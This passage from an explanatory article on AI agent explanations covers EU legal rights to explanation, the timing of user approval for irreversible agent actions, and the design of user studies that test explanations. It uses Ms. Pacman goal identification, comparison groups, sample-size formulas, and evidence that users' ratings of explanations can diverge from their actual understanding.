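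The Court decided that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result from their personal data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so providing a complex formula or the algorithm is not sufficient. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's.

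The words "actually applied" effectively require the explanation to be faithful, so a plausible reason that played no part in the assessment would not be enough. The information is also meant to help the person dispute the decision. An applicant who learns that a mistakenly recorded debt caused the refusal can contest that record.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to clear and meaningful explanations of the role an AI system played in a decision about them and of the decision's main elements. Organisations must provide these explanations when they use most of the types of system the Act lists as high-risk, including ones for recruitment, education and credit. The decision must have legal effects on the person or affect them similarly seriously, and the person must consider the effect harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right still applies when a human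 makes the final decision, as long as it is based on the system's output.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for this right. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 86 is not one of those duties, but it depends on the high-risk category, so people may not be able to rely on it until the later dates.

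Both rights concern decisions that organisations make about people, whether or not the software is an agent. A bank's agent that rejects a loan application by itself could fall under both. An agent that ranks job applicants for a manager fits Article 86 more clearly, since the data protection right is aimed at decisions without meaningful human involvement. Neither right would normally help the owner who wants to know why her robot avoids the stairs. The gym member whom another person's agent removed from a waiting list would probably have no claim either, because losing the place is unlikely to count as a serious enough effect.

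In ordinary transactions, a record of what the agent said or did may be more useful than an account of its reasoning. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) mentions a case in which Air Canada's customer service software promised a passenger a price that the airline did not want to offer, and the airline ended up liable. To make such a claim, the passenger must be able to show what the software promised, but it is mostly up to the airline to work out why.

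### While a correction is still possible

Desai and Riedl propose giving explanations both before an agent acts and after it makes a mistake, partly so that users can understand when and how to reverse what it did. The timing of an explanation determines what the user can do with it. A traveller who learns that a fare is non-refundable before the agent books it can refuse, but if she learns this afterwards, she can only understand why she cannot get her money back.

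If an agent does something irreversible before it asks, the exchange is "notification rather than control", as *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* puts it. A message like "I have moved you to the 20:15. Is that all right?" looks like a request for approval, but the traveller's answer may no longer matter.

*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends matching oversight to the impact of an action. For low-risk browsing, a log and a check afterwards may be enough, while high-impact actions generally call for a preview, confirmation or explicit approval. Payments, deletions, permission changes and messages to other people do not all need the same oversight, but designers should decide explicitly which kind each one gets. The paper also recommends that agents prefer reversible actions, such as saving a draft instead of sending a message, or moving files to a recycle bin. The user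 can then still act on an explanation that arrives an hour later, by discarding the draft or restoring the files.

Requiring approval only for irreversible actions might also keep interruptions low. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich searched 355,942 logged actions by coding agents for commands that are hard to undo, such as recursive deletions, and found 1,148. An agent that asked only about these would have interrupted the user about once every 310 actions, or roughly once every five sessions. The real number of irreversible actions is probably higher, because the search looked for a few known commands and might have missed others, such as an email to a customer or a payment through an online service.

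Whether an action is reversible can also depend on other people's rules. Software can easily cancel a ticket, but the airline decides whether to refund the fare and may allow only a few hours to cancel. The traveller needs to know the deadline before it passes. If she finds out the next day that the agent misread the date, she can use its explanation to support a complaint or a claim for compensation, but not to stop the charge or get back a seat that the airline has sold to someone else.

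## How user studies test an explanation of an agent

Researchers can test an explanation without asking anyone to read it. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2024) do this in *XRL-Bench* for methods that rank the inputs behind an agent's decision. Their software hides the inputs that a method ranks highest and checks whether the agent's action changes. It also checks whether the ranking stays roughly the same after a small disturbance. They prefer such tests partly because people tend to favour simple explanations, so a study with people may measure persuasiveness.

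That is a good reason not to let participants judge faithfulness. But hiding inputs cannot show whether the robot's owner would know what to do about the stairs. That requires a study with people, and such studies are fairly rare. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 74 papers on explainable reinforcement learning, of which 16 included a user study.

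### The user and the action

Researchers first have to decide who an explanation is for and what it should help that person do. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) points out that an explanation that helps a researcher find a fault may not help an end user decide when to trust an agent. Gyevnar and Towers add that researchers often call an explanation successful without testing it with its intended audience and for its intended purpose. They define an explanation as actionable if it can affect what people do. Mansi and Riedl's definition is broader and also includes explanations that only give people a new belief.

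A user study can test whether the owner can get the robot to take the short route without reprogramming it, because she either succeeds or fails. The broader claim that she "understands the robot" is too vague to test.

Asking people to predict an AI's decisions is easier than testing how they make decisions with its help, but the results may not carry over. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) compared the two tasks using a simulated AI that judged the fat content of meals in photographs. In one experiment, people predicted what the AI would decide. In another, they judged the meals themselves with the AI's help. People trusted and preferred different explanations in the two tasks. Buçinca and colleagues argue that a prediction task forces people to pay attention to the AI and its explanations, while people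 making a decision can ignore both.

### Tasks with a known right answer

Gyevnar and Towers compare several tasks that researchers can score objectively. They present the first four in the table as tests for debugging, the next two as tests for human-agent teams, and time as useful for both. The last two columns expand on their remarks about how a good score can mislead.

| Task | What participants do | How they could do well without understanding the agent | When the explanation gives away the answer |
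|---|---|---|---|
| Next action | Say what the agent will do next | Guess, if there are few actions | It states the action |
| Goal | Pick the agent's overall goal from a list | Pick the goal a person would have | It names the goal |
| Sub-goal | Say what the agent is trying to do over the next few steps | Pick whatever is nearest to the agent | It names the next stage |
| Changed situation | Find a change that would alter the agent's action | Pick the object that looks out of place | It shows the changed situation |
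| Team performance | Complete a task with the agent | Be good at the task already | It tells them what to do |
| Conflict | Work beside the agent while researchers count clashes | Keep out of the way and do little | It tells them where to stand |
| Time taken | Do any of these tasks against a hidden clock | Answer quickly and carelessly | It states the answer, which leaves nothing to work out |

Asking participants to predict the next action suits an owner who wants to plan around her robot, as long as the action is one she would notice. An agent may take thousands of steps to reach a goal, and a single turn of a wheel is too small to plan around, so it is better to ask which route the robot will take.

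People can also predict an agent's action correctly for the wrong reason. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) scores action and intent separately when it grades explanations of a rescue agent. If the agent moves south to get closer to some rubble, an explanation that it will move south towards an unexplored room gets the action right and the intent wrong. Researchers could grade participants' reasons in the same way.

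Identifying a goal is more useful to someone choosing between robots. Researchers set up the task by training several agents in the same environment with different rewards, so they know what each agent learned to pursue. The owner in the stairs example already knows that her robot is heading for the other room. She doesn't know that it lost points near stairs, which a list of overall goals might not include.

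Sub-goals matter more to someone supervising an agent, because a traveller who can tell that her agent is about to pay still has time to stop it. But researchers have no agreed way to determine an agent's true sub-goal, so they may have to label the stages by hand, which makes their answer key partly a matter of opinion.

Finding a change to the situation that would alter the agent's action is the task that best suits an owner, although Gyevnar and Towers list it under debugging. Participants can choose among altered situations or edit the situation in interactive software. Finding the smallest change that would work takes a lot of computing, but an owner doesn't need the smallest one. Researchers can check her answer by running the agent in the situation she chose or edited.

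Measures of team performance and conflict suit studies of people who share a job or a space with an agent. In a household, how often the robot and its owner block each other in the hallway may be more relevant than any quiz. None of the tasks directly measures whether people stop an agent at the right moment, decline to use it or contest what it did. A study of stopping could show people a mix of runs that end badly and runs that look odd but end well, then count how often they stop each kind.

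### Naming what went wrong in the kitchen

Singh and colleagues came close to testing whether outside users can change a situation. They trained agents to make coffee in a version of *Crafter*, using fictional recipes with ingredients such as lava so that participants could not rely on common sense. The kitchen stayed the same throughout training. They then removed, moved or blocked an object, and the agents failed or wasted time.

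The 70 participants had to work out what had changed in each of four scenarios. They chose one of four objects and one of four phrases describing what had happened to it, so a random answer had a 1 in 16 chance of being right. Everyone saw a video and four snapshots of the agent at work. The 37 people in the explanation group also saw a generated picture next to each snapshot, showing the surroundings in which the agent would have acted correctly.

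| What the researchers had done | Correct with generated pictures | Correct without them |
|---|---|---|
| Removed an object that the recipe did not need | 27% | 3% |
| Moved an object that it needed | 86% | 33% |
| Blocked an object that it needed | 62% | 27% |
| Removed an object that it needed | 84% | 42% |
| All four | 65% | 27% |

The differences were statistically significant in every row. The group with the pictures averaged 3.55 minutes per scenario and the group without them averaged 3.68, so the pictures did not seem to slow people down.

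The pictures gave away much of the answer, because participants could compare them with the snapshots and look for the difference. This is less of a problem than in a test of general understanding, since an owner who could see the difference would have what she needed. The larger limitation is that participants named a change without making it. Singh and colleagues suggest that such explanations could help people control an agent by altering its surroundings, but acknowledge that they did not study this directly.

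Their agents would also have been poor subjects for such a study, because the researchers deliberately trained them to depend on one layout so that they would fail. Putting a missing object back would presumably have fixed the failure, but adding something new, such as a stair gate, might have caused another.

### Choosing what to compare

Researchers need comparison groups to interpret a score. In the coffee study, 27% of the answers from people without the generated pictures were correct, about four times the rate expected from guessing. The video, the snapshots and ordinary reasoning had evidently helped them. Each kind of comparison group rules out a different reason for a good score, as the table shows with the household robot.

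| Group | What participants see | What a comparison with this group can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation, robot unseen | A floor plan | That people could have worked out the answer from general knowledge |
| Watching only | The plan and a video of the robot's route | That watching was enough |
| Uninformative explanation | The same, and "The robot took the route that suited it best" | That any sentence would have helped |
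| Rival explanation | The same, and the expected value of each route | That an existing method works as well |

Studies often call the comparison group "no explanation", as Madumal and colleagues did with people who only watched their *StarCraft II* agent. Gyevnar and Towers recommend including a no-explanation group in every study, to check whether people score close to chance or lean towards certain answers. They suggest that in some cases this group could read a plain description of the agent's next action.

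Uninformative explanations, also called *placebic* explanations, are harder to write than they look because they must sound like explanations without telling participants anything they don't already know. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) used "This move is the most advantageous" in a chess study whose participants already knew that the program recommended the best moves. The informative version for the same puzzle was "This forks the king and rook with your pawn."

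*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), a later paper by the same researchers, used all three conditions to test advice about when to claim a US state pension. Its 189 participants, in three equal groups, chose ages at which imaginary people should claim. They practised on ten cases, with or without explanations, and then took a test of ten more without help. The advice came from a calculator rather than an agent that acts, but the design would work for either.

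| Explanation during practice | Average error in the test, in years |
|---|---|
| None | 2.87 |
| Uninformative | 3.05 |
| Informative | 2.52 |

People who read informative explanations made significantly smaller errors than people who read uninformative ones (p = 0.0025). Their errors were not significantly smaller than those of people who had no explanation (p = 0.073), but they earned significantly higher accuracy bonuses than either group. An uninformative explanation can be an easier comparison than no explanation, because it may distract people or waste their time. This can make the method under test look better than it is, so a study also needs a group with no explanation.

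Shymanski and colleagues also tested whether the uninformative explanations were equivalent to no explanation. This requires a separate test, because failing to find a difference does not show that two groups are the same. Researchers choose a margin they consider too small to matter, then test whether the difference falls within it. Here the margin was 0.5 years, and the two groups counted as equivalent. But the informative explanations beat no explanation by only 0.35 years, which is also within that margin. A margin is too wide if it exceeds the benefit researchers hope to find.

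Another way to make an uninformative explanation is to show people a real one from a different case, which keeps the style and length the same. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) tested this in a task about judging the size of a prediction model's errors. Accuracy was 47.9% with the right explanation, 45.8% with one written for another case and 45.0% with none, and the differences were not significant. However, a swapped explanation can contain false statements about the case at hand, which could mislead people. For example, the robot's owner might read about a wet floor when the floor is dry.

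The groups in a user study should differ only in the explanation. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Increasing User Trust in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), people who saw explanations of a game-playing agent first had about 15 minutes of extra training, with many examples and a chance to ask questions. If they did better afterwards, the training could be the reason. Researchers should also describe the agent to every group in the same words. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) reports experiments on whether merely telling people that a system adapts to them changes their expectations and performance.

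### One condition per person, or several

Each person sees one kind of explanation in a *between-subjects* design and several in a *within-subjects* design. A within-subjects study usually needs fewer participants, because researchers can compare each person's results across explanations and differences in ability matter less. However, what people learn from one condition carries over to the next.

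In *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021), participants predicted what a simulated car would do on a highway, first without an explanation and then, for the same tasks, with one. Any improvement could have come from the explanation or from practice. Buçinca and colleagues avoided this problem in their study by showing half of the participants one type of explanation first and the other half the other type first. They used separate groups for the no-AI and no-explanation conditions, and these groups never saw an explanation.

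Changing the order doesn't help if a single explanation reveals a lasting fact. An owner who has read that the robot avoids stairs will still know it in the next round, so the stairs study needs separate groups, though each owner can still see several houses. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) combines the designs by giving each participant one of three teaching methods and teaching them about robots in two different settings, in random order.

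### Recruiting people and keeping them

Participants should resemble the intended users. Online panels make it easy to find people who have never built an agent, but these people still need to understand the task. *Can you see how I learn?* (2025) introduced its participants to reinforcement learning in plain language. To make abstract learning tasks more realistic, it presented them as everyday jobs done by service robots.

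*Comprehension checks* test whether people understood the instructions, and *attention checks* test whether they are still reading. Buçinca and colleagues excluded 17 of 200 people from their prediction experiment for their answers to questions such as what colour the sky is. Towers and colleagues checked comprehension at the start of their survey and before each type of explanation, and said afterwards that they would add attention checks throughout.

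It is safest to exclude participants before the software assigns them to a group. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) compared two ways of explaining a planning program to people who were using it to reach a better plan. The analysis kept 131 people who had finished the study, completed at least two rounds and opened the explanations at least once. If one version put off less patient participants and the other did not, the remaining groups would not be comparable. People who never read an explanation can't show how well it works, but if many people never open it, the study should count that as a failure of the explanation.

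Payment can affect effort too. In a pilot of the chess study, Shymanski and colleagues paid a bonus only for puzzles solved without errors, and people stopped being careful after making a mistake. The researchers then changed the scheme so that each mistake cost a fifth of the bonus for that puzzle.

### Deciding what a correct answer means

Researchers have to choose whether the explanation stays visible during the test. In *ReShap* (2026), participants infer an agent's action while looking at a readable version of its policy, so the task measures how well they can apply an explanation they can still see. In *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), participants saw explanations while watching an agent, then predicted new behaviour from what they had learned. A robot's owner resembles the first group if she can ask it a question whenever it surprises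 her, and the second if she has to plan tomorrow from something she read today.

The test should also contain situations that the explanation did not cover. In the *StarCraft II* study by Madumal and colleagues, four of the eight prediction tasks repeated a causal chain that participants had already seen, with different numbers. Success on those tasks shows that people can reuse an explanation, but unfamiliar tasks would better test whether they understand the agent.

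The chance level depends on the number of options and on what researchers count as a correct answer. Someone who guesses between up and down is right half the time, but gets two predictions in a row right only a quarter of the time. A guess among four possible goals is also right a quarter of the time. People's habits can affect scores more than these odds do. In a house with a conspicuous staircase, many participants might choose a stair gate whatever the explanation, which is another reason to include a group that watches the agent without getting an explanation.

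### Including cases where the agent is wrong

Appropriate reliance means relying on an agent when it is right and not when it is wrong. A study in which the agent is always right can test only whether users rely on it when it is right, so a traveller who accepts every booking without looking would get a perfect score.

Buçinca and colleagues therefore made their simulated AI wrong on 6 of the 24 questions. The errors came at the same positions for every participant, because an early mistake might make people more suspicious for the rest of the study. Someone who always followed the AI would be right 75% of the time.

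Even then, overall accuracy can hide how people make their decisions. The table shows two invented groups of travellers who check bookings made by an agent that is right 75% of the time.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted correct bookings | 90% | 80% |
| Rejected wrong bookings | 20% | 50% |
| Overall accuracy | 72.5% | 72.5% |

Group B catches more than twice as many errors but also rejects more good bookings. Which group does better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If the ticket is non-refundable, most people would probably rather act like group B. Researchers should therefore report the two rates separately.

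How often the agent errs in a study is also a compromise. If it is wrong in half of the cases, people will quickly become more suspicious than they would be at home. If it is wrong once in 100 cases, the study will have too few errors to measure anything. Ratings of trust cannot replace these test cases. The "trust calibration task" in *ReShap* has people rate their trust in each agent's decisions on a five-point scale, but trust is well calibrated only if it rises and falls with how often the agent is right.

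### How many people a study needs

The grid-world study by Alabdulkarim and colleagues can help in choosing a sample size. With 21 people in each group, 85.7% of those given Experiential Explanations got both predictions right, compared with 66.7% of those given $Q$-values, but this 19-point difference was not statistically significant.

Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist, and want at least an 80% chance of detecting one that does. The second figure is the study's *power*. A common approximation gives the number of people needed in each group:

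$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the success rates that researchers expect in the two groups. The value 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and 0.84 to the 80% power. For the grid-world percentages,

$$n = \frac{7.84 \times (0.857 \times 0.143 + 0.667 \times 0.333)}{0.190^2} \approx 75$$

To detect a gap of this size reliably, the study would have needed about 75 people per group, or 300 across its four groups, but it had 81 in total. With 21 people per group, it had about a one in three chance of detecting a real gap that large.

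A study needs fewer people to detect a larger gap. It would need 31 per group to detect the difference between 85.7% and the 55% of people who succeeded without an explanation, but about 315 per group to detect the difference between 76.7% and 66.7%. Planning around the observed 19-point gap may be optimistic, because the percentages come from so few people that the real gap could easily be smaller. Testing an explanation against several others also makes a false positive more likely. A simple correction for three comparisons raises the number needed to detect a 19-point gap from 75 per group to about 100.

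Several answers from one person provide less information than the same number from different people, because someone who understands the first scenario will probably do well on the others too. The overall result in the coffee study comes from 280 answers by 70 participants, but the test treats them as if they came from 280 people. The results for each scenario avoid this problem because each participant contributes only one answer per scenario.

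### A test for the robot and the stairs

A study could test whether an explanation helps an owner change what her robot does. It would give the explanation to adults who have never programmed a robot and ask them to alter a hallway so that the robot takes the short route.

The researchers first train the robot in many simulated houses, penalizing it for going near open stairs or a glass cabinet but not for going near gated stairs. Training has to include gates and different furniture layouts, or the robot may not respond sensibly to them. The researchers then build six new houses in which the robot takes the long way. Each house has the same six options: close a stair gate, move the cabinet, roll up a rug, switch on a lamp, move a chair, or leave the hallway alone and allow time for the detour.

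| Houses | Why the robot takes the long way | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Two | The short route passes open stairs | Close the gate |
| Two | The short route passes the glass cabinet | Move the cabinet |
| Two | The short route passes two staircases, and there is only one gate | Leave the hallway alone |

Before recruiting anyone, the researchers run the robot with every option in every house to confirm that the table is correct. If closing the gate doesn't change the route, they have to fix the robot or drop the claim that the explanation helps people change the route.

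Participants answer a comprehension question about the floor plan, and the software then randomly assigns them to one of four groups. Everyone sees a plan of each house and a video of the robot's detour. The first group sees nothing else. The second also reads that the robot took the route that suited it best, the third reads the expected value of each route, and the fourth reads the explanation under test, such as "The short route passes the stairs." The researchers use the explanations exactly as the system generates them, including any mistakes, because an owner would get the mistakes too.

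In each house, participants choose one option and predict which route the robot will take afterwards. The prediction helps separate people who expect their change to work from people who are guessing. The simulator runs the robot with the chosen change, but participants don't see the result until the end, so they can't learn by trial and error. They earn a bonus for each correct response.

The main measure is whether a person responds correctly in at least five of the six houses. Fewer than one person in a thousand would do so by random guessing. A person who always closes the gate would be right in two houses, and one who blocks or moves whatever is named in the explanation would be right in four. Reaching five therefore takes some attention to whether the change can work.

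To detect a rise from 40% to 60% in the share of people reaching this score, the researchers would need 95 people per group according to the formula, or 380 in total. They would decide in advance that the explanation must beat both watching the agent without an explanation and reading the uninformative sentence. Because an explanation that works could still fail either comparison by chance, they might recruit more people. The analysis would include everyone assigned to a group.

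An extra house at the end could let participants try one change after another and see each result. If people who only watched the robot find the gate on their third attempt, the explanation saves them two attempts. Saving two attempts may matter little when a change takes one click, but a good deal when it means buying and fitting a gate. A smaller follow-up with a real robot could test whether people still make the change when it takes money and an afternoon.

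The manufacturer could also use the pattern of errors to improve the explanation. If many people given the explanation scored exactly four because they closed the gate in the houses with two staircases, they understood what the robot avoids but didn't notice that one gate was too few. The manufacturer could then change the sentence to "The short route passes two staircases" and run the test again.

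## Why users' ratings of an explanation can mislead

Many studies show people an explanation and ask whether they now understand the agent. This takes far less work than the test with the robot and the stairs, for which researchers would have to train a robot, build six simulated houses and recruit at least 380 people. The answers are useful for some purposes, but people can feel that they understand an agent and still be unable to say what it is trying to do.

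### What researchers ask

Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, define satisfaction with an explanation as the degree to which users feel they understand the system. Their questionnaire consists of statements about the explanation, for example that it is satisfying, has enough detail, seems complete, is useful to users' goals and lets them judge when to trust the system. Alabdulkarim and colleagues asked about several of the same qualities. Most of these statements describe how an explanation seems to users, but judging when to trust the system is an ability, which researchers could test by asking users to tell good outputs from bad ones.

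Hoffman and colleagues had eight volunteers use the questionnaire to rate good and bad explanations of everyday technology, such as cruise control. The bad explanations were sparse and contained irrelevant details and some false statements. The good ones scored 42.75 on average and the bad ones 30.00, a difference that narrowly missed significance. The result suggests that people can tell a careful explanation from a poor one, but they might still rate a false explanation highly if it is well written.

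High ratings on several qualities are also weaker evidence than they seem, because they may all reflect one general impression of the explanation. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) analysed ratings of explanations in 30 scenarios and found that explanations rated highly for one quality, such as completeness or trust, tended to get high ratings for the others.

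That impression still matters to a manufacturer, because an owner who finds the robot's explanations confusing will probably stop opening them. Buçinca and colleagues think trust and preference may predict whether people will pay attention to an AI and follow its recommendations. Hoffman and colleagues point out that many users may be willing to adopt a system based on a shallow explanation. Ratings are therefore a reasonable way to estimate whether people will read an explanation, accept it and keep using the agent, although counting how many owners still open the explanations after a month would be better.

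According to work summarised by Shymanski and colleagues, researchers who aimed to make algorithms transparent, influence trust and reliance, or help people debug models have mostly measured usefulness and satisfaction. Whether an explanation achieves any of these aims depends on what people can work out from it, and they may misjudge how much they can.

### Guessing what Ms. Pacman wants

Towers and colleagues compared people's ratings of explanations with how well they could identify an agent's goal. They trained four agents to play *Ms. Pacman*. One earned points for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and the ghosts the pills make edible, and one for every moment it stayed alive. The fourth lost points for every moment it stayed alive, so its goal was to lose a life as quickly as possible.

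The 100 participants, recruited online, saw four kinds of explanation:

- a *training video* of what the agent had done in a similar situation during training;
- the *expected rewards* for each of the next 40 steps, as a chart with a description in words, much like a longer version of the drone's table;
- the *next action*, stated in a sentence;
- a *saliency map* of what most influenced the next action.

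Participants answered four questions with each kind of explanation, choosing from the four goals each time, so random guesses would be right 25% of the time. They then rated each kind from 1 to 5.

| Explanation | Correct goal | Confidence | Ease of identifying the goal | Help in understanding the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training video | 53.0% | 3.48 | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| Expected rewards | 34.9% | 2.94 | 2.61 | 3.01 |
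| Next action | 28.7% | 3.25 | 3.06 | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 2.98 | 2.72 | 3.23 |

The training videos came first on every measure, so a designer who relied on ratings would have chosen the best explanation but misranked the others. The expected rewards had the second-highest accuracy but the lowest ratings. The next action was rated almost as highly as the videos for understanding, although people who saw it did little better than chance.

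A sentence such as "Ms. Pacman will move left" is easy to read, but it is consistent with almost any goal. When asked about the agent's goal, participants may instead have rated how well they understood the sentence. Towers and colleagues suggest that one reason for the low ratings of the expected rewards is that participants had to know what a reward is and how an agent learns from it.

Participants also said how confident they were in each answer. With the videos, they were right more often when they were more confident (31% of the time when unconfident, 56% when confident and 60% when very confident). With the next action, they were confident or very confident in 220 of their 400 answers, but only about 28% of those 220 were right. The redesigned display for checking Magentic-UI's work may have had a similar effect, since people felt about as sure of wrong answers as of right ones.

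The study used only four questions per explanation, and some participants said the task or the explanations confused them. The agents also made some moves that did not suit their goals, which would mislead anyone inferring those goals from their behavior. Four explanations are too few to establish how ratings and accuracy are related in general, but they are enough to show that a high rating does not guarantee that people have understood.

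### Whether only one method beat chance

The paper's abstract states that only one of the four methods did better than random guessing. But the expected rewards averaged 34.9%, well above the 25% expected from guessing. With 400 answers, guessing would usually give an average between about 21% and 29%, if the answers are independent. The results for the next action and the saliency map fall inside this range.

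The claim makes more sense when the results are separated by goal. People who saw the expected rewards identified the agent that was trying to lose a life 50.5% of the time. For the other three goals, they averaged 29.7%, which is barely within the range that guessing would produce over 300 answers. The goal of losing a life therefore accounts for about two thirds of the method's advantage over chance.

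That goal was the only one with negative rewards, so participants could identify it from the minus signs without considering the size or frequency of the rewards. The explanation was still useful here, as an owner might well want to know that all her robot's expected rewards are negative. But if two of the four goals had involved penalties, the minus signs would not have been enough. To tell the other three goals apart, people had to connect the amount and timing of the rewards with what an agent would earn for dots, ghosts or survival, and few seem to have managed it.

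Only the training videos produced results clearly above chance for every goal, from 40.5% for eating dots to 69.3% for eating pills and ghosts. Towers and colleagues say this later in the paper, and it is more accurate than their earlier claim.

A popular guess can also make an explanation look better than it is. When the explanation was the agent's next action, participants were right in 46.5% of their answers about the agent that was trying to survive. But they chose "survive" in 144 of their 400 answers overall, including about a third of those about the other agents. Towers and colleagues suspect that people preferred to believe an agent was trying to survive or eat dots rather than die.

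### Why saliency maps led people to the same wrong answers

The participants who saw saliency maps tended to agree on the wrong answer instead of making the scattered mistakes that random guessing produces. For all four agents, the goal they chose most often was incorrect. They most often thought that the agent trying to lose a life was eating dots, and that the agent eating dots was after pills and ghosts.

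Towers and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between what people consider important for a goal and what neural networks use to pursue it. Suppose the agent whose goal is to lose a life uses the remaining dots to work out where it is in the maze. The map would highlight the dots, and viewers who think that dots matter only to an agent that eats them would choose eating dots as its goal. They would all be wrong, even though their reasoning was sensible and the map could be faithful, since the dots did influence the agent.

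The study did not test this explanation, but when a map shows only what mattered, people have to supply the reason themselves. If a reason seems obvious, a robot's owner can end up more confident than if she could not read the map at all. Asking her neighbours would not help if they find the same reason obvious.

### Preferring the explanation that helps less

Buçinca and colleagues showed in 2020 that ratings can favour the less helpful explanation. Their simulated AI judged the fat in meals and explained its answers either by showing photographs of four meals it classed as similar or by listing the main ingredients it had recognised.

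| Task | Explanation people trusted and preferred | Explanation that helped people notice the AI's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the AI's answer | Photographs | Not applicable |
| Judge the meal with the AI's help | List of ingredients | Photographs |

If a designer had asked people making real decisions which explanation they trusted, she would have chosen the list, and her users would have missed more errors. Asking people who were predicting the AI's answers would have led her to choose the photographs.

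People who saw the photographs had to work out which ingredients mattered, whereas the list identified them. This extra work may explain why people caught more errors with the photographs but liked them less. In one case, the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, which a user could discover by comparing the pictures with the meal.

Most later studies have found that ratings are a poor guide to performance. *Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026) reviews several of them. Hase and Bansal found that people's ratings of whether an explanation showed a system's reasons did not predict whether they could anticipate its output. Buçinca and two colleagues (2021) found a trade-off between how highly people rated a system and how well they performed with it. Another comparison found that people also trusted the systems they considered explainable,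 but that the link with accuracy was only modest.

Explanations that users rate highly sometimes do give them a good understanding of the agent. In the *StarCraft II* study by Madumal and colleagues, the basic causal explanations did better than mere lists of variables on both users' predictions and their satisfaction. The training videos in *Ms. Pacman* also did well on both. But only the test of understanding, not the ratings, showed that users had understood the agent.

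### More trust and better-placed trust

Trust ratings can also mislead because a higher score is not always better. Suppose a traveller uses two agents for 100 bookings each, and the first gets 90 right and the second gets 60. She can accept a booking unchecked, or check it and find any mistake, but she cannot tell which bookings are wrong without checking. The invented figures below show what she does when the agents give plain explanations and when they give more polished ones.

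| | Plain: first agent | Plain: second agent | Polished: first agent | Polished: second agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her trust, out of 5 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| Bookings accepted unchecked | 80 | 20 | 90 | 80 |
| Mistakes among these | 8 | 8 | 9 | 32 |

The polished explanations raise her average trust from 3.0 to 4.25, so they would look like a success in a study that reported only this number. But she also accepts 41 mistakes instead of 16. With the plain explanations, she makes 100 checks, 80 of them on the agent that needs them. With the polished ones, she makes only 30, which saves time but leaves her treating the two agents almost alike. An explanation that lowered her trust in the second agent even further could be an improvement.

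Hoffman and colleagues say that users have a mixture of justified and unjustified trust and mistrust. A user may reasonably trust an agent with one task and not with another. Hoffman and colleagues recommend measuring trust repeatedly while people use a system, because a single strange error can make someone doubt everything the system does afterwards. All the trust questionnaires they reviewed measure trust as a fixed state, after people have finished their tasks.

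An explanation can raise trust by hiding a reason for doubt. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which people trusted a biased model almost ten times more when they saw misleading explanations than when they saw truthful ones that revealed the bias. The misleading explanations would therefore have scored much higher on a trust questionnaire.

### Two recent uses of trust ratings

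*CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) offers high ratings as evidence that its explanations help people understand and trust agents. Its method draws a graph for a simple strategy game, with arrows showing, for example, that more barracks lead to more long-range fighters, which lead to fewer heavy enemy units. Participants rated the graphs of particular situations 4.63 out of 5 for helping them understand what the agents were doing. They gave 4.38 for confidence that the agents would act as the explanations suggested, and 4.75 for how well the explanations matched the agents' strategies.

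Only eight people took part, all experienced players of strategy games. They also rated a second kind of graph, which summarised whole games, 4.50 for understanding. But the paper reports no ratings for explanations from any other method, so we don't know how these players would have rated an ordinary explanation. One player thought two arrows between a pair of unit types contradicted each other until the experimenter explained that they showed a trade-off, and a user at home would not have had that help.

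Zhang and colleagues also ran a small prediction test, which is more informative than the ratings. All eight answers were correct with the graphs, compared with four of eight with a display that ranked features by importance. If each person answered one question with each display, four people were right only with the graph and nobody only with the other display. Chance alone would favour the graph in all four cases about once in 16 times. At least one question was also close to the content of the graph, since it asked which of the agent's units would be affected first if the enemy built more heavy ones. The researchers call the study exploratory and say they did not design it for statistical comparisons.

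*ReShap* calls its trust rating a "trust calibration task". In its study, 50 participants used a decision tree to work out an agent's next action in four *Ms. Pacman* situations, then gave one overall trust rating. They judged only this tree, so the study could not show whether they would have trusted a worse one less. The paper is also unclear about which tree they saw. The tree printed in the paper begins by checking feature 13, but the four questions list values only for features 2, 4 and 12.

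*ReShap* could have tested whether participants' trust was calibrated. It copied the same *Ms. Pacman* agents into several simpler forms, which played very differently. For one agent, the decision tree scored almost as many points as the original, while a linear formula scored only 41.9% as many. Participants could have watched both copies play and rated their trust in each. If they had trusted the formula as much as the tree, a high average rating would have been a sign of misplaced trust.

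### Reporting ratings and performance together

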